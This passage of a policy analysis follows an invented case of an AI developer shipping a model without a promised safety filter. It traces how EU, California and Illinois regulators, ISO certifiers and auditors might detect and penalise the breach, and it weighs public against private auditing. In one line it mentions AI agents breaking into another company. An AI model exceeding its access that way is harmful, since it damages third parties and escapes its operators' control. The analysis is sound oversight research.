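- The laws of December 2026 still apply in 2028.

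The dates that follow are also assumptions, based where possible on how fast each institution has worked so far.

### February and March: the AI Office

A business that builds on the model is the outsider most likely to notice the breach. Suppose a Dutch firm sells a study aid for chemistry students, and on 14 February its staff find that the aid answers questions the developer's own app refuses. The firm can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An employee of the developer could also report the gap through the whistleblowing tool. AI Office staff might spot it in the Model Report, but only if the developer had described its safeguards honestly.

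The Office would probably begin with written questions. According to Mätzler, it sent the developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 in August 2026. If the answers were poor, it could test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer turn off logging of their activity, so that the company can't find out which questions they asked and fix only the model's answers to those. An Illinois auditor has a less specific right, to "materials".

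The same regulation lets the Commission block a model before opening formal proceedings, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. This partly makes up for the gap in Article 93, which lets the Commission require stronger safeguards only after an evaluation. The Commission could issue an order in late February, while the filter was still missing, but the developer would promise a fix within days, and the Office, which prefers dialogue, would probably accept.

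A fine would take much longer. The Commission would have to show that the company broke Article 55, since breaking the code is not enough, and that it acted intentionally or negligently. The executive's decision should settle intent. The company would then have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. None of the Commission's early cases against large online platforms produced a fine within a year, so early 2029 is an optimistic guess for a fine here.

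The public might see nothing until then. The Dutch firm would know a little more, because the Commission must hear a complainant's views before closing proceedings that began with a complaint. A blocking order would be hard to hide, since customers would lose access to the model.

### April to June: a voluntary audit and a lawsuit

A voluntary auditor could publish before any court or regulator had acted. METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic 85 days after its staff started work. An auditor who started on the day of the release and worked at that pace would publish on 26 April 2028. She could easily find the gap by comparing the framework with the records of what the company switched on.

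This assumes that the developer hired someone competent, showed her those records and gave up any veto over her report. The White House accord requires none of this. An executive who already knew about the missing filter could limit the audit to the company's own app, where the filter worked. The public would then read a favourable report that could be entirely accurate. Even after an honest report, the developer would lose only some customers and some of its reputation, unless an official used the report as evidence.

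California's attorney general could hear about the filter from the Dutch firm, a watchdog group or an employee. California allows employees who work on these risks to sue over retaliation themselves and to ask for a court order, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the developer fired an engineer for complaining, her lawsuit could make the breach public even if the state did nothing.

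California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If the Dutch firm disclosed its missing filter on 15 February and the state moved at the same speed, it would sue on 12 June. The state might well take longer, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, whereas the missing filter has hurt nobody. Outsiders could read the state's complaint once it was filed, but they could not use the public-records law to look for evidence of the breach before then, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports, employees' reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from that law.

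The state would have a fairly strong case. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and the false statement in the transparency report would be a further violation. If a court counted one violation of each kind, the company would pay at most $2 million under SB 53. Under the older consumer laws, the state could also ask for $2,500 per violation and an order requiring the company to keep the filter on.

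### September and October: the certifier and the Illinois auditor

If the ISO certifier makes its yearly visit in September, the filter will have been working for six months, so the auditor would have to find the breach in old records. She would find it if she happened to sample this release and the company's procedure required someone to confirm that each promised safeguard was on. If the procedure required only an executive's signature, she might see the signature and move on. The certificate may not cover the version sold to businesses.

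If she did record a serious failure, the developer would have to correct it or risk losing the certificate and any customers whose contracts require one. The public would most likely see no change in the certificate's registry entry.

The Illinois auditor has a better chance, because her main task is to compare the company's conduct with its framework. On the invented calendar used earlier for an Illinois developer, she starts in March and delivers her report on 30 September. The company publishes a redacted copy on 30 October, almost nine months after the release. The text from the Illinois General Assembly also requires her to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. Her report should therefore cover both the missing filter and the executive who overruled the engineers. The developer could still redact how the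 filter works, and perhaps which danger it was for.

The board ought to know much earlier. Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and to share employees' reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any the employee accuses. If an engineer reported the breach this way in February, the directors would find it hard to claim in May that they didn't know, but they would not have to tell anyone outside the company.

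Illinois must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. If a listed company has posted no audit, outsiders can ask why, which a job applicant in New York City cannot do. But the list would omit any developer that never filed.

The penalty would be at most $1 million for a first violation. If a court treated the false statement as a subsequent violation, it could impose up to $3 million more, for a maximum total of $4 million. The attorney general may also decide not to sue, given that the filter has worked since March.

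### What the penalties amount to

Suppose the developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $5.7 million an hour. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about that level in late 2026. The table compares this developer with one that has a hundredth of the revenue.

| Maximum penalty | At $50 billion a year | At just over $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue | About $17 million, or 12½ days' revenue |
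| California, per violation, and Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 0.002% of revenue, or 10½ minutes' worth | 0.2%, or 17½ hours' worth |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | 0.006%, or about half an hour's worth | 0.6%, or a little over two days' worth |

The EU figure for the smaller company assumes an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. At that rate its turnover is below €500 million, so the €15 million limit in the European Commission's text applies, which is slightly more than 3% of its turnover.

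The smaller company has to earn just over $500 million because both states' heaviest duties apply only above that figure. If it had earned exactly $500 million in the previous year, Illinois would not require a framework or an audit, and the company could drop the promised filter without breaking either state's rule about following a framework. The EU has no such revenue threshold.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls California's $1 million maximum penalty "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage companies to comply. It may have that effect on a company that has only just crossed the threshold, but that seems unlikely for one that takes in $1 million within minutes.

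### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain. If releasing the model a month early raises that month's revenue by 10%, the large developer gains about $417 million, ignoring costs. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of paying that fine were above 28%. If the developer expected the Commission to impose only half the maximum, the chance would have to be above 56%. The $4 million penalty in Illinois would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught.

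For the smaller company, the gain is about $4.2 million. The EU's maximum fine deters it if the chance of being fined is at least 24%, nearly the same threshold as for its much larger rival, because the fine grows with revenue. The Illinois total of $4 million falls just short of the gain. The state penalties are therefore not absurdly low for the smallest companies they cover, but they don't grow with revenue.

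Several institutions are more likely to catch the breach than one. If the EU, California and Illinois each had an independent one-in-five chance of catching it, the chance that at least one did would be 49%. The true figure is probably lower, since all three might depend on the same Dutch firm or the same engineer. Even if Illinois caught the breach, the company would not necessarily have to pay the EU's fine.

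The formula also leaves out several things that matter:

- An order can cost more than a fine. Assume that the large developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and that blocking the new model stops half of them. A 30-day block would then cost about $410 million, almost exactly what the early release gained.
- A court may count each affected customer as a separate violation, but a company can't easily predict this when it decides whether to release.
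- Customers may leave. This would hurt more if a rival sold something equally good, and less if every developer had similar problems.
- The executive who makes the decision doesn't pay the fine. He may care more about his bonus, or about losing his job as the leaders of Philadelphia Electric did after Peach Bottom.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If an engineer had forgotten to switch the filter on, the company would never have weighed the penalty against the gain. A check before release would catch that mistake, but an audit in September would not. If someone had used the model in February to make a pathogen, a fine that cancels the company's gain could still be tiny compared with the harm.

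### The cases against the five jobs

Enforcement needs a checkable rule, access to evidence, a judgement, publication and a consequence. The table shows who is responsible for each in the main cases, including the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| Case | Rule | Evidence | Judgement | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Detailed code, but the company sets acceptable risk | Strong legal powers | The Commission | Largely up to the Commission | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
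| California | The company's own framework | Subpoenas | A court | Public once the state sues | Small penalties under SB 53; court orders under older laws |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clear on management, silent on dangerous models | Interviews and sampled records | A private certifier | Little beyond the certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| Illinois | The company's own framework | "Reasonably necessary" materials | An auditor the company picks | Redacted yearly report | Small penalties, if the state sues |
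| White House accord | Four general promises | Whatever the company allows | An auditor the company picks | Optional | None set |
| METR at Anthropic | A threshold open to interpretation | Deep, but Anthropic could refuse | METR | Heavily redacted report | None that METR could impose |
| Gujarat after its reforms | Numerical pollution limits | Measurements at the plant | Randomly assigned auditor, then the regulator | Reports go to the plant and regulator | Closure, mostly for extreme polluters |
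| US financial audits | Established accounting and auditing standards | Company accounts; inspectors see the auditor's files | An audit firm, with the PCAOB checking its work | Inspection findings, without company names | The PCAOB can fine or bar auditors |
| New York City | Clear calculation, but employers decide whether they need it | Data on past selections | An auditor the employer picks | A summary, if the employer posts it | Modest fines; no duty to stop using a biased tool |
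| EU platform audits | Many duties, some vague | Access under the law | An auditor the platform picks | Audit and reply, within three months | Large fines, but apparently not because of the audits |
| INPO | Industry standards above the legal minimum | Two weeks on site | Inspectors from the industry | None | Dearer insurance and pressure from peers, with the NRC behind them |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Management practices without pollution limits | The company's own | The company | No independent findings | No expulsions |
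| FRONTIER Act | The company's framework, with federal minimums | Staff interviews and access to systems | A licensed evaluator, then Commerce | Redacted reports | Suspension, and penalties that grow daily |

A system that is weak in one column of the table can fail even if it is strong in the others. New York City has the clearest calculation in the table, but officials can't tell who should have made it. Money also matters less than who has the power to stop an activity, as at Peach Bottom.

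### What each institution would have to add

A regulator such as the AI Office can already impose a serious consequence. To make its outcomes transparent as well, and to use its powers soon enough, it would need to:

- publish a short notice when it opens or closes a case, giving the finding and the promised repair but not the dangerous details
- say publicly whether it accepts a serious finding by an outside auditor, by a fixed date
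- employ enough technical staff to test a model within days of a credible complaint.

California would also need penalties that grow with revenue and a power under SB 53 itself to order a repair.

A standards body can't enforce a safety code alone, because it has no authority to punish anyone. It could contribute most by writing a standard that states which test results must stop a release, so that a company cannot satisfy it with a signature alone. Certifiers would have to test the version on sale, sometimes arrive unannounced, and publish each certificate's scope and any serious failure. A legislature or a large group of customers would then have to make losing the certificate expensive, for example by refusing to buy from a developer without one.

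An audit regime like the one in Illinois needs the most additions:

- Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor and set her fee.
- She should be able to test the released model and question staff.
- The law should set a deadline for her report, and she should say whether the redactions are fair.
- A serious finding should oblige the developer to repair the fault by a certain date or stop selling the model, with a quick appeal to a regulator.
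- An inspector should regularly check the auditor's own work.

Even with all of this in place, an annual audit would have found the missing filter months too late. For the most dangerous capabilities, the auditor would have to confirm before the model's release that the promised safeguards worked.

### Public or private auditors

The example leaves open whether the person testing the filter should work for the government or a private firm. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for deciding this and studied nine auditing systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

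They divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and they consider four kinds of auditor: a public body, an outsider whom a public body appoints, an outsider whom the company selects, and the company's own staff. The method has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if outsiders could suffer severe harm, if the risks are uncertain, if checking the company's claims is costly or if the information is sensitive. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor it has appointed.
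2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A large number of audits that involve little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that best fits both answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests that need deep access to a model or involve dangers such as biological weapons. Private firms could handle simple benchmark tests and most audits of management and security. A public body would accredit these firms and punish poor work. In the invented case, government testers would try to get pathogen instructions out of the model, and a private auditor would check who approved the release.

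The method's result depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The researchers scored each industry from 1 to 3 on measures such as risk, market concentration and the sensitivity of information. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so someone who thinks the risks are small could use the same three steps to justify a mostly private system. Some of the measures are also crude, such as the score for how uncertain an industry's risks are, which is based partly on the length of its ISO standards.

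### How many people a public body would need

To estimate staffing, Stein and colleagues divided the number of people who do auditing work at each American regulator by the revenue of the industry it oversees. They scaled the result to a $25 billion industry, their figure for American generative AI in 2024. Aviation's ratio gives 600 to 900 people, medical devices 100 to 200, power-grid cybersecurity 250 to 400, and nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. Accounting, radio devices and credit ratings each give fewer than 30. Stein and colleagues expect a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States to need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains highly critical and a few companies dominate it.

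These figures, which the researchers called rough approximations, are now dated. OpenAI's revenue alone is twice the industry total they used. Applying aviation's ratio to OpenAI would give it about 1,450 auditors, which is surely too many, since a model does not become harder to test because more people pay for it. The nuclear estimate is especially unreliable because it scales up from about 40 people who oversee a very small market.

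Their other estimate, from a survey of 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits, is probably more useful. It suggests that one to three people could document a company's risk and quality management in two to eight weeks. If the risks prove serious, having experts attack a single model to find dangerous capabilities could take 10 to 100 people for a month. The AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety in July 2026, so one test at the top of that range would need more than twice that many people.

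The accounting figure could mislead a government that wants to leave AI audits to private firms. It counts two officials at the SEC, who handle appointments to the PCAOB's board and approve its budget, and leaves out the PCAOB's own inspectors. The PCAOB's budget is more than $360 million, so supervising private auditors properly costs far more than "fewer than 30" people would imply.

### Where the cases fit the method, and where they don't

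The Gujarat experiment and X's replacement of a critical auditor both support the worry that auditors chosen by the companies they audit will be lenient to keep the work. Nuclear power is also consistent with this worry, since a public regulator inspects the plants itself.

But INPO fits none of the four kinds of auditor. It is not a public body, its inspectors are not the operator's staff, and an operator can't realistically choose someone else. Its inspectors' skill suggests that where the risks call for a public body, an industry body can also be worth having, provided the public one exists too.

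The advice to leave management audits largely to private firms is harder to accept. TÜV Rheinland's audits of PIP were mostly management audits, and they missed the fraud. Stein and colleagues do want public oversight of such auditors, which might have helped. But auditors can't always assess management separately from the model. Whether OpenAI followed its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how autonomously the model could work, so an auditor would have needed access to it to answer the question.

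The FRONTIER Act departs from what Stein and colleagues recommend, because it would give the most sensitive assessments to licensed private firms and let the developer choose the firm. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which the Department of Energy would do the testing, is much closer to their recommendation.

The method also stops once the auditor has judged the evidence. Stein and colleagues advise governments to link audits to publication and enforcement, and advise companies to commit in advance to what they will do after a given result, but their analysis covers neither subject. They also did not measure how well any of the nine systems works. They looked at who does the auditing and assumed that a system works better when its auditors suit the industry's conditions.
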